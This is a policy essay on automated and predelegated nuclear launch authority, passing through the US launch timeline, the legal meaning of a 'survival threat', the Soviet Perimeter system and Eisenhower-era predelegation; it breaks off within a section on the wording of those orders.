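# Can autonomy in nuclear launch systems be limited to threats to a state's survival?

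## Launch authority and the meaning of "survival threat"

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state decides on, orders or prevents the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American version comprises some 250 separate ground, air and space systems, including warning satellites, radars and modified Boeing 747s that would serve as flying command posts. These systems support the president, who alone has launch authority, the recognised right to order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the first written version of this rule to a National Security Council paper of 1948. The president may take advice, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

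Nuclear launch systems have used machines since the 1950s, mostly to find and track incoming aircraft and missiles. Some states have also built, legislated for or proposed systems that would launch nuclear weapons with little or no human decision. The Soviet Union's Perimeter is the best known. Advocates of such a system usually attach a condition, roughly that the state's survival must be at stake. It is hard to judge whether a state can hold the system to that condition, and whether outsiders could tell, without knowing how an ordinary launch works and what judges and governments have meant by survival.

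### From warning to launch

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, laid out the American launch sequence for one scenario, a Russian missile attack. Each step below is listed with Blair's timing and the role that a machine plays, or could play, in it: informing people, recommending a course of action, deciding or executing.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | The machine's part |
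|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors and send the data to warning centres | Informs |
| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear threat to North America | Informs; could recommend a confidence level |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach | Informs |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options | Could recommend an option |
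| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight and computers update the predicted targets | Informs |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Could recommend, or decide |
| 17–20 | The president names an option and proves their identity; the Pentagon's command centre sends the order | Could execute |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, target and unlock the missiles, and send launch signals | Executes in part; could execute all of it |
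| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Executes |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States | |

Under a rule that officials call dual phenomenology, the United States looks for evidence of an attack from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. In Blair's timeline, the radars confirm the attack between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, by which time the president has already heard the strike options. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under enough pressure could order a launch before the ground radars had added any information.

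Estimates of the president's thinking time vary. Blair's schedule leaves about seven minutes, while the Congressional Research Service reports analysts' estimates of less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time officers need to establish that an attack is under way and rule out a false alarm, leaving two or three minutes at best.

After the president decides to launch, people still have to carry out several steps. The president uses a code on a card, the "biscuit", to prove their identity. The command centre turns the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Two-officer missile crews compare its codes with codes from a locked safe; on a submarine, four people have to take part. These checks establish that the order is genuine, but they don't test whether the attack is real. They can also fail. Blair mentions in a footnote an exercise in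 which Strategic Command mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one.

An override is a person's power to stop, cancel or switch off a launch process that has begun. For a silo-based missile, that power ends at around minute 22. According to Hays (2026) in *On the Precipice*, crews can recall bombers, but nobody can disable an intercontinental ballistic missile in flight. This short deadline applies mostly to silo-based missiles, so a president willing to risk losing them could wait. On Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing at 35 to 40 minutes, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers need eight hours or more.

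Machines already provide much of the information for launch decisions. Hays dates the automatic recognition of missile plumes by satellite to the 1970s. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, describe a debate about AI that centres on warning, targeting and decision support. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon gives using AI in nuclear operations a lower priority than using it in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work on cybersecurity continues.

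The boundary between recommending and deciding is the most likely to fail. Officials pledge to keep a human in the loop, meaning that no weapon is launched unless a person actively approves it. A president with three minutes to decide and one option highlighted on the screen would meet that definition, but might do little more than assent. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can cause this even when every component works as designed.

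### When, where and whether

Autonomy in nuclear launch can mean control over when, where or whether a weapon is used. The distinction is older than computers. On 25 July 1945 General Carl Spaatz, the commander of US strategic air forces in the Pacific, received a directive to drop the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed visual bombing. Spaatz had some freedom over the date and the city, but his superiors had already decided that the bomb would be used. Knight-Boyle, who quotes the directive, also notes a small contradiction in President Truman's memoir, where Truman claims the final decision on where and when but says a page later that Spaatz had latitude on both.

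Under the directive, additional bombs would also be dropped on the same targets as soon as the project staff had them ready, without a further decision. The trigger condition, meaning the set of facts that must register as true before a subordinate or a system may act, was little more than the arrival of another bomb. Knight-Boyle, citing the historian Alex Wellerstein, notes that Truman later ordered the atomic bombings to stop. This override worked because there was time for it.

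Machines already have some of this autonomy in limited forms. American silo missiles launch on a pre-programmed five-minute schedule, so once a person has given the order, a computer sets the exact second of each launch. Launch computers also load the targets for a numbered war plan. A machine with autonomy over where to strike would also choose among targets, or reassign a missile when its target had moved. Strategic Command's planners do that work now, and lawyers review their plans, even those drawn up in a crisis. Autonomy over whether to strike distinguishes an automatic retaliation system, which can order or release a nuclear strike with little or no further human decision once its trigger condition is met.

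Decisions about whether, when and where to fire overlap. If a system can choose when to fire and has no deadline, it can delay indefinitely, which amounts to deciding not to fire. If it may fire only when the state's survival is threatened but can choose any target, it could bring another country into the war. A limit on whether a system may fire is therefore incomplete unless someone also specifies when and where it may fire.

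### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons must always work when the rightful authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Hays calls this pair of demands the always/never rule; specialists also speak of positive and negative control. To meet the first demand, a crew aboard an E-6B flying command post can launch the silo missiles if an attack knocks out the launch centres on the ground. To meet the second, most US nuclear weapons carry permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a weapon inert until it receives the right code, and no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Hays remarks that designers wanted these locks to slow the process down, an aim that conflicts with software that engineers tune for speed.

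Controls loose enough to guarantee a launch make a false alarm more dangerous, but tightening them enough to stop every mistaken launch raises the odds of a missed attack, meaning a real attack that the system fails to recognise or answer. Su and colleagues warn that greater reliance on AI may raise both risks, and that the fear of missing an attack can drive states to automate more widely and faster. That fear has some basis, since on Blair's timeline, stealthy cruise missiles launched from Russian submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection until they reached their targets.

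A trigger condition involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but moving the threshold without improving the sensors reduces one error only by increasing the other. An engineer has to set that threshold in advance, without having observed the kind of war it is meant for.

### Why states turn to automation

A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill a state's leaders or cut them off from their forces. It troubles planners because a state could keep its weapons safe, for example on hidden submarines, and still have nobody left who could order their use.

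The first American remedy was to launch faster. In an interview in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair dated the present procedure to the early 1960s, when missiles could arrive in 30 minutes, or 15 from a submarine, and planners concluded that the United States had to respond before it lost its command system. This led to launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack and before its warheads land. Lewis calls this launch under attack, but Hays uses that phrase for a launch after the first detonations and adds the option of riding out the whole attack before responding. American officials deliberately leave unclear which of these they would choose.

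Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, divides launch on warning into early detection, a quick presidential decision and a rapid launch. Detection and launch leave little time to save. Satellites detect an attack within a minute, and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, gives launch times of two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. A state that wants to go faster will therefore try to shorten the time people take to assess the attack and decide. Su and colleagues expect the pressure to be strongest where a state doubts that its forces could survive a first strike; such a state may adopt launch on warning, automate more, or do both. A state can also respond to this pressure without automation through predelegation, in which a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to launch under stated conditions.

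Leaders may have too little time to decide on a launch, or they may already be dead, and these problems require different automated systems. A system meant to save time must act on sensor reports, before anything has exploded. A system meant to replace dead leaders can wait for nuclear explosions on the state's own soil, which are much harder to mistake for something else, so it could more plausibly be limited to threats to the state's survival. But it would have to work with damaged communications, when silence from the capital might mean that the leaders are dead or only that a line is down.

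The Congressional Research Service describes a disagreement over whether prompt launch is necessary. Critics point to false alarms during the Cold War and argue that a president without the option would have to wait for better information. Defenders answer that the president can already wait, and that a president and advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. That answer is fair for the present system, but it relies on people who know what else is happening in the world that day. If a machine makes the decision, the trigger condition has to provide the same protection against misreading a warning.

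### What counts as survival

A survival threat is an attack that would end a state or its ability to govern and defend itself. States draw the line differently, and the most quoted legal wording leaves nearly everything about it open. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the court found that such use would generally break the law of armed conflict, but declined to rule either way on an extreme case of self-defence in which "the very survival of a State would be at ...".

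The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, and it passed on the casting vote of the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui. The seven opponents did not share a view. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) records that Judges Shahabuddeen and Weeramantry had also voted against the finding that international law contains no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons, while Judges Schwebel, Oda and Guillaume had voted for it.

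The International Court of Justice left legality undecided, so the passage should not be read as permission. The Court also gave no test for survival and named nobody to apply one. It is slightly unclear whose survival counts, because the reasoning concerns a state that uses nuclear weapons when "its very survival" is at stake, while the formal conclusion refers to "a State", which could include an ally. The Court noted that no government defending limited nuclear use had specified the precise circumstances that would justify it. Shahabuddeen (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, thought that if nuclear weapons could be lawful at all, it would be only in that extreme case. He also noted states' "flexible references" to "vital security interests", a broader category than survival because a state can lose many such interests and still survive.

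Russia's published threshold for nuclear use has changed. The June 2020 doctrine, informally translated by the American research organisation CNA in *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), allowed a nuclear response to attacks with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and to a conventional attack "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy". The test of existence had stood since 2010, according to *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). President Putin replaced it on 19 November 2024. Under the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), a conventional attack qualifies if it creates a "critical threat" to the "sovereignty and (or) territorial integrity" of Russia or Belarus. Because of the "(or)", a critical threat to territory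 alone now meets the test, even if the state could lose that territory and go on existing.

The list of conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons also grew. Both versions include reliable data on ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies, and enemy action against sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, a clause plainly meant to cover decapitation strikes. The 2024 list extends to attacks with weapons of mass destruction on Russian forces and facilities abroad. It also newly includes reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic vehicles that cross the Russian border. Arms Control Today's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* places the change days after reports that President Biden had decided to let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles deeper into Russia. Putin had previewed the change in September, so those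 reports cannot fully explain it, but the war clearly influenced the revision.

Both versions leave the decision to the president, and the conditions they list permit nuclear use without requiring it. If an engineer had to build an automatic trigger from the 2024 list, sensors could not detect a "critical threat" to sovereignty, because that is a judgement about where events are heading. They could detect a missile launch or a mass of drones crossing the border, so the engineer would have to rely on those conditions, which are broader. A few ballistic missiles with conventional warheads would fit the wording without endangering the Russian state. A legal limit written in terms of survival would have to be translated for the machine into launches, explosions or lost signals, which can occur when the state's survival is not at stake.

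Outsiders would have trouble seeing any of this. The Russian Foreign Ministry's text allows the doctrine to be adjusted as circumstances change. It also lists an adversary's uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among the principles of deterrence. A foreign government that asked for proof of a limit on when or where Russia would use nuclear weapons would be asking it to give up some of that uncertainty. American officials would have little basis to object, because the United States is deliberately ambiguous too.

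Any system meant to launch only when a state's survival is threatened raises three questions: what triggers it, who can stop it, and who can check that the limit holds. The ordinary American process provides a baseline. A president's order triggers a launch, and the law does not confine that order to cases of survival; the United States has never renounced using nuclear weapons first. The president can hold back while deliberating but, according to Lewis, cannot cancel the order afterwards if the alarm proves false. As for checking, the Pentagon must send Congress an unclassified description of each new set of presidential guidance on nuclear use, but the guidance itself stays secret.

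## Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, is a Soviet system for ordering a nuclear counterstrike after a decapitation strike. It entered service in January 1985, and Russia still has it. It is the closest real example of a launch system limited to threats to a state's survival. Most of the public evidence comes from retired Soviet officers and engineers, who disagree about whether a person or a machine gives the final order.

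### The launch sequence

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that in the late 1960s a high-level Soviet commission recommended that the country plan to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. Under that plan, a launch order had to reach the surviving missiles even after the attack had wrecked the communications network. Engineers therefore developed the command missile, a rocket that carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcasts the launch order as it flies.

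A command missile can launch only after several steps. Podvig writes that in peacetime the launch equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reports an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the highest military command, sets up a conference call that probably has to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command", which makes a launch possible but does not order one. It also authorises a reserve command post to give the order itself under certain conditions.

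Other writers seem to describe the same step under other names. The journalist David Hoffman, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, calls it the "permission sanction". Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, calls it a "fail deadly" message and says it contains part of the unlock codes. Blair says the General Staff sends this message and doesn't mention politicians, so if he is right, the military could switch the system on by itself.

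The activation requirement is meant to prevent peacetime accidents and launches by a bunker crew acting alone. In a 1992 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Hines asked General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, whether an earthquake could set the system off. Korobushin answered that it was not on, and would be switched on only in a crisis. That safeguard depends on what counts as a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party adviser on defence who joined the same interview, said that his department had considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and had organised night shifts so that somebody was always on duty. Officials who thought this way could have justified keeping Perimeter active for years, though there is no evidence that anyone would have done so.

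Once active, the system looks for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Korobushin said it used three signals: light, radioactivity and overpressure (the jump in air pressure from a blast). Requiring several signals together should rule out an earthquake, which shakes the ground without a flash or radiation. Waiting for explosions also rules out a false alarm from the early-warning system, like the one Soviet satellites produced in September 1983.

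The system then checks for contact with the command. This check is supposed to keep Perimeter from acting while anyone with launch authority can still order a strike. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, describes it from interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter. If the sensors seemed to show a nuclear hit, the system would test whether any line to the General Staff's war room still worked. If one did, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without more signs of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that living officials could order a counterstrike themselves. If no line worked, launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. Podvig similarly writes that the reserve post has to establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are lost.

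In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman described the bunker as a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. The three or four officers inside had a checklist of three conditions: the switch was on, the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders were cut, and there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were met, they could launch the command missiles. A human crew might recognize a false alarm even when every reading is consistent with a nuclear attack.

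Blair reconstructed a test of the whole chain that took place on 13 November 1984. The General Staff activated a radio station in the Moscow military district from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The station sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. The command missile flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a long-range missile, which took off towards Kamchatka. Blair wrote that in a war the command missiles would spend 30 minutes crossing all the Soviet missile fields and would fire the weapons directly, including those on trucks, without any action by local crews. Unlike an American missile crew, nobody further down the chain could refuse the order.

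The flashes and shock waves in these conditions show that a bomb has exploded, but not who sent it or whether more are coming. Accounts differ on how large the attack must be. General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990, told Hines that seismic activity had to indicate a massive hit, while in Thompson's version a single weapon might be enough. Perimeter has little autonomy over where to strike, because it passes an order to missiles that already have their targets. Blair describes the response as a massive salvo, and nothing in his account would reduce it for a smaller attack.

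### Who gives the final order

Hines and his team at BDM, a Pentagon contractor, asked several former Soviet officials about an automatic trigger that would fire the command missiles on sensor readings alone. The National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, published the interviews in 2009. Four of the officials gave conflicting accounts.

| Official | Former post | Account of the automatic trigger |
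|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | It exists and needs nobody to push a button, but is off except in a crisis |
| Vitalii Kataev | Senior adviser on defence industry, Communist Party Central Committee | It was operational by the early 1980s; officials would switch it on by hand in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff officer and adviser on doctrine | The military considered the idea and rejected it as too dangerous |
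| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | He and his staff designed it, but the chief of the General Staff turned it down |

The even split is misleading, because Korobushin and Kataev are not fully independent witnesses. The interviewers tried to keep their subjects apart, but they spoke to Korobushin in Kataev's office, with Kataev taking part. Surikov's testimony is harder to dismiss, because he was describing his own design and had no obvious reason to say that it "was never realized" if it had been. His institute's director and the party secretary for military industry had both approved the design.

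Surikov also told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected the trigger on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines nine months earlier that the system existed. Korobushin may have been describing the command missiles, which did exist, and confusing the rejected trigger with them. He may also have been content to let Americans believe in it. The confusion is understandable because the command missiles had two triggers, as Rijmenants (2010) notes in a summary of Kataev's testimony, and only one of them was properly called "Dead Hand". Even Danilevich, who denied that anyone built the automatic version, agreed that the command missiles were real. He distrusted the automatic version because "automation is automation" and it could start a nuclear war by accident.

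Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, leave open whether the automatic trigger ever became fully operational. Podvig cites Soviet documents that record a 1980s proposal to switch on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and warn the adversary that it was on. The documents also show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the command system never operated in that mode. Hoffman also reports that the Soviets drew up plans for full automation but backed off because of the risk.

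Blair's 1993 article is the main published case for the opposite view. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had corroborated key details. He wrote that a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else is automatic. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought this unlikely but by no means impossible. Blair seems to have softened the claim by 2007, when he described the retaliation as semi-automatic in a Slate article.

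Blair and Yarynich may have differed more in emphasis than in substance. Both describe a crew in a bunker that must act before the rockets launch, but they differ on whether the crew may refuse. If the crew's only task is to turn a key when the lights come on, a human is still in the loop but makes no decision. Podvig says the crew's degree of autonomy is unknown. On the evidence, the Soviet Union most likely designed a fully automatic version, rejected it and left the last step to officers, but no outside researcher has established how free those officers are to refuse.

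An officer in the bunker might not feel very free to choose. Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do if he were alone underground, with the sensors tripped, a checklist to follow and every sign that the enemy had just destroyed his country. "I cannot say if I would push the button," Yarynich replied. His uncertainty is somewhat reassuring, given that he had helped to build the system, but a planner who wanted guaranteed retaliation would see it as a defect.

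### The American counterpart

The United States also had command missiles. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System put a radio package on Minuteman missiles to broadcast launch orders to bombers, submarines and silos if other links failed. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* stresses that somebody first had to actively decide to use it. When Danilevich claimed that the two countries had built the same thing, Hines pointed out that in the American system a person had to push a button to launch the rocket.

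The United States also had seismic and radiation sensors for monitoring nuclear tests, but according to Thompson it never connected them to its missiles, for fear of accidents. Some American analysts have since proposed an equivalent of Perimeter. Blair notes that during the Cold War, Washington prepared for a decapitating strike by predelegating launch authority, under much the same conditions as Perimeter's, which were lost contact and signs of nuclear detonations.

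A limit on autonomy is hard to check from outside, because a rocket that relays a president's order looks the same in flight as one that sensors have fired. American intelligence tracked the 1984 Soviet test and saw two missiles, launched 40 minutes apart, in what seemed an ordinary exercise. Outsiders learned what had been tested only from interviews years later, and those interviews did not settle who or what would give the launch order in a war.

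### Perimeter and the pressure to launch early

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made the world safer because it let Soviet leaders wait when warned of a possible American missile attack. Without a backup, a leader who waited might be killed before ordering retaliation. Launching at once could therefore seem safer, though it would be catastrophic if the alarm were false. With Perimeter, the leader could switch the system on and wait. If the alarm was false, nothing would explode, so the system would not launch. Retaliation would still follow a real attack, even if the leader was killed. Thompson quotes another Soviet veteran, Aleksandr Zheleznyakov, who said the purpose was to cool down "hotheads and extremists" on the Soviet side.

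The command procedure fits this argument well. Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s, wrote in the margins of Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces that the order to retaliate could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Podvig published the notes through the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) and inferred that leaders had no irreversible choice to make until they had firm proof of an attack, and that they could probably have absorbed an accidental launch of a few missiles without firing back. Apparently, even the general secretary could not skip the preliminary command.

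It is less clear how much Perimeter contributed to this patience. The Soviet Union adopted a policy of riding out an attack more than a decade before the system entered service. According to Podvig, it did so because American missiles in the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy the Soviet force, and because Soviet radars, given the country's geography, could not detect an attack early enough to leave time for a decision. Hardened silos then made it more plausible that missiles would survive. Perimeter strengthened the existing policy of waiting by making it harder to defeat with a strike on the leadership.

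Some of the officials remembered a policy of firing much earlier. Korobushin, who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, said that the main aim had been to be able to launch as soon as sensors detected American launches. By his figures, radar confirmed an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, so the leaders could spend more than 10 minutes deciding and still fire in time. Surikov told Hines that the basic Soviet position was to strike first in a crisis, because knowledgeable leaders doubted that their systems could survive an attack and respond.

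Part of the conflict is over the meaning of a term. Korobushin used *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, roughly a retaliatory-meeting strike, to mean a launch before impact. Khromov's note defines it as a launch after some warheads have already landed, and Podvig comments that other writers often apply it, apparently wrongly, to launch on warning. The disagreement isn't only about the term, though, because Korobushin's timings make sense only for a launch before impact. Podvig's view that the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning is probably right about the procedure, which he has traced in more detail than anyone else cited here, but Korobushin's testimony suggests that at least some senior officers were preparing for a faster launch.

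Surikov's remark also points to a condition of Yarynich's argument. A backup calms leaders only if they trust it and enough missiles would survive for it to command. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, said that Russia would have to replace retaliation with a doctrine of pre-emption if the United States put missiles in Europe. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translated a news report of his comments that also described Perimeter as modernised. If a former commander who knew about Perimeter still thought pre-emption might become necessary, the system had not removed the pressure to launch early. Podvig also reads Russia's current doctrine as allowing launch on warning, although he suspects that the wording may be meant mainly to keep an attacker guessing.

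Because the preliminary command is not a launch order, Podvig notes, the threshold for sending it is not prohibitively high. This makes it useful to a nervous leader, but leaders are also likely to send it on a false alarm. Safety then depends on the explosion sensors, the communication lines and the crew until somebody switches the system off.

### When silence is the trigger

Perimeter may act only when its last condition is met, which is that it has lost contact with the leadership. Leaders would need that same contact to stop it, so they lose their override at the moment the condition is met. Better engineering can't prevent this. A dedicated line for a stop signal would count as contact while it worked, so the condition would not be met, and if the line failed, the signal would not arrive.

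This matters because silence doesn't always mean that the leaders are dead. Danilevich told Hines's team that he and his colleagues feared "super-EMP" weapons, nuclear weapons that explode at high altitude and knock out control equipment without necessarily killing anyone in a bunker. A leader could survive such an attack, decide not to retaliate and have no way of telling the reserve post.

The two remaining checks, explosions and lost contact, are also less independent than they appear. Suppose that each day the sensors have a one in a thousand chance of wrongly reporting an explosion, and the lines have a one in a thousand chance of failing. If these faults were unrelated, both would happen on the same day about once in a million days. But one real nuclear explosion near Moscow, from an accident or a limited attack, could set off the sensors and cut the lines at the same time. This is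 more likely if, as Blair describes, the sensors look for explosions near the radio station. A large country can survive as a state after losing its capital, but people in the bunker might be unable to tell the loss of the capital from the destruction of the state. RAND researchers who mapped the routes to an accidental nuclear war included the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of their three main scenarios.

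More communication lines would help, since silence is stronger evidence of an attack when many separate links have to fail. The rocket forces' central command post is in a bunker 30 metres underground at Vlasikha, near Moscow, where four shifts take turns on duty, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2019). Danilevich listed further command centres for the army, the navy and the air force's long-range bombers. But extra centres protect against a mistaken launch only if the reserve post has to check them all. Podvig's list of conditions mentions the leadership and the General Staff's central post. If that list is complete, an admiral with working radios and good reason to think the war was over might not be able to prevent a launch.

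The argument has limits, because leaders can cancel the activation while the lines still work, and the waiting period in Thompson's account gives them up to an hour if the attack seems to have stopped. The officers in the bunker can also decline to launch. The dispute over their role matters because they are the only override that survives the loss of contact. The automatic version that Akhromeev rejected would have had no override after contact was lost. The crew's choice doesn't last long, however, because once the command missiles are broadcasting, restoring contact cannot recall the missiles they have launched.

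### A secret deterrent

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, like the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which fails to deter anyone because the Soviets have not told anyone about it. *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) reprints Thompson's explanation, which is partly that the Soviet state was secretive in general and feared that the Americans could disable the system if they knew about it. Thompson's more interesting reason, which came from Yarynich, is that the Soviets built Perimeter to deter themselves, so only their own leaders had to know about it.

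The fear of sabotage had some basis. By Thompson's account of the logic, an attacker who knew the rules could destroy most of the Soviet command but leave one line to the war room working, and Perimeter might shut down as if someone were still in charge. Deterrence therefore conflicts with reassurance. To convince other countries that the system fires only in an extreme case, Russia would have to reveal its trigger conditions, which an enemy would need to get around it.

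Because the system was secret, an American planner who believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation had no reason to drop that belief. The rejected proposal to announce the automatic mode in a crisis was meant to fix this. Danilevich said that Moscow tried in other ways to convince others that retaliation was certain, for instance by declaring that it would answer even one American nuclear weapon with its full force. He then admitted that these declarations were propaganda, and that in reality the leaders would have met to discuss what to do.

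Russian officials have since become more willing to mention the system, but not to explain how it works. In 2011 the commander of the rocket forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter was operational. In November 2020 President Putin urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control (The Moscow Times, 2020). In the summer of 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev referred to the Dead Hand in an online exchange with President Trump. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

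It is unclear from these statements what now triggers the system or what its crew is allowed to do. Podvig expects the basic procedure to be the same as in Soviet times because the geography that shaped it has not changed, though he concedes some details may differ. Yarynich could not say in 2009 whether the officer in the bunker would press a button or turn a key because, he said, Russia kept upgrading the system.

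## Advance orders to human commanders: the United States and Britain

Perimeter passes launch authority to a bunker crew once explosions and dead phone lines suggest that the leadership is gone. The United States and Britain prepared for the same situation by giving written orders to senior officers. American presidents used predelegation, which authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they had no time or no means to reach the president. British prime ministers write a letter for submarine captains to open if the government has been destroyed, and the letter may tell them not to fire. In both countries, a person has to judge whether the conditions for following the orders have been met.

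### Eisenhower's instructions

American predelegation began with air defence. In 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of MIT, recommended giving the military advance authority to fire nuclear weapons at Soviet bombers, because there might be no time to ask for permission once radar had picked them up. President Eisenhower granted that authority in April 1956. By 1961 these anti-aircraft weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American arsenal, according to research by the historian Christopher Bright, summarised in the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

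Eisenhower approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959, he approved instructions for the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, according to the chronology in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The National Security Archive (2001) reports that the defence secretary could also order retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States if the president and his successors could not be reached.

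A commander could act only if an attack was under way and, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. How hard the commander had to try to reach the president depended on the kind of attack. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described four cases in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). By then Johnson had approved an updated version of the advance orders, which he understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

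| Situation | Duty to contact the president first | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space, still in progress | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | None, on the same terms | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
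| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort that would not cost the commander his forces | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Only the third case comes close to a threat to national survival, and one bomb on one American city would have satisfied its wording. The fourth goes well beyond threats to survival. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, points out that the assault on American forces did not have to be nuclear. If the Warsaw Pact had overrun US troops in West Germany with tanks, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first.

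Officials did consider a survival test for a related question, when general war begins. A National Security Council paper enclosed with *Memorandum From Gray to Haydn Williams* gave two possible answers: when sizeable American and Soviet forces are fighting, or only when "the survival of the US is at stake". Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's special assistant, remarked that the paper's wording came from efforts to get the State and Defense Departments to agree on what the issues were.

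The instructions came with several safeguards. Commanders had to make sure they did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and the authority lapsed as soon as they could reach the president. Before retaliating for an attack on the United States, they had to authenticate the attack using procedures the president had approved. Burr reports that Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and that each had to certify that nobody else had seen them.

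Under the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Atlantic commander had to identify every possible line of communication in advance and try them all. If the bombers took off, their crews had to know that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. A more worrying rule allowed the commander to "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States", but only after he had established that communications were impossible. Censors have removed much of the surrounding text, so the full order may have required more. The surviving text requires less evidence than Perimeter, which checks for nuclear explosions as well as lost communications.

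### Arguments over the wording

Eisenhower took a close interest in how commanders might misread the instructions. In September 1958 he spent about an hour and a half on a draft with Gray, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray*. Eisenhower emphatically rejected one of the draft's examples of an "attack", a submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port. He said that the navy had other ways of dealing with a submarine, and that the intrusion seemed to him similar to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea.

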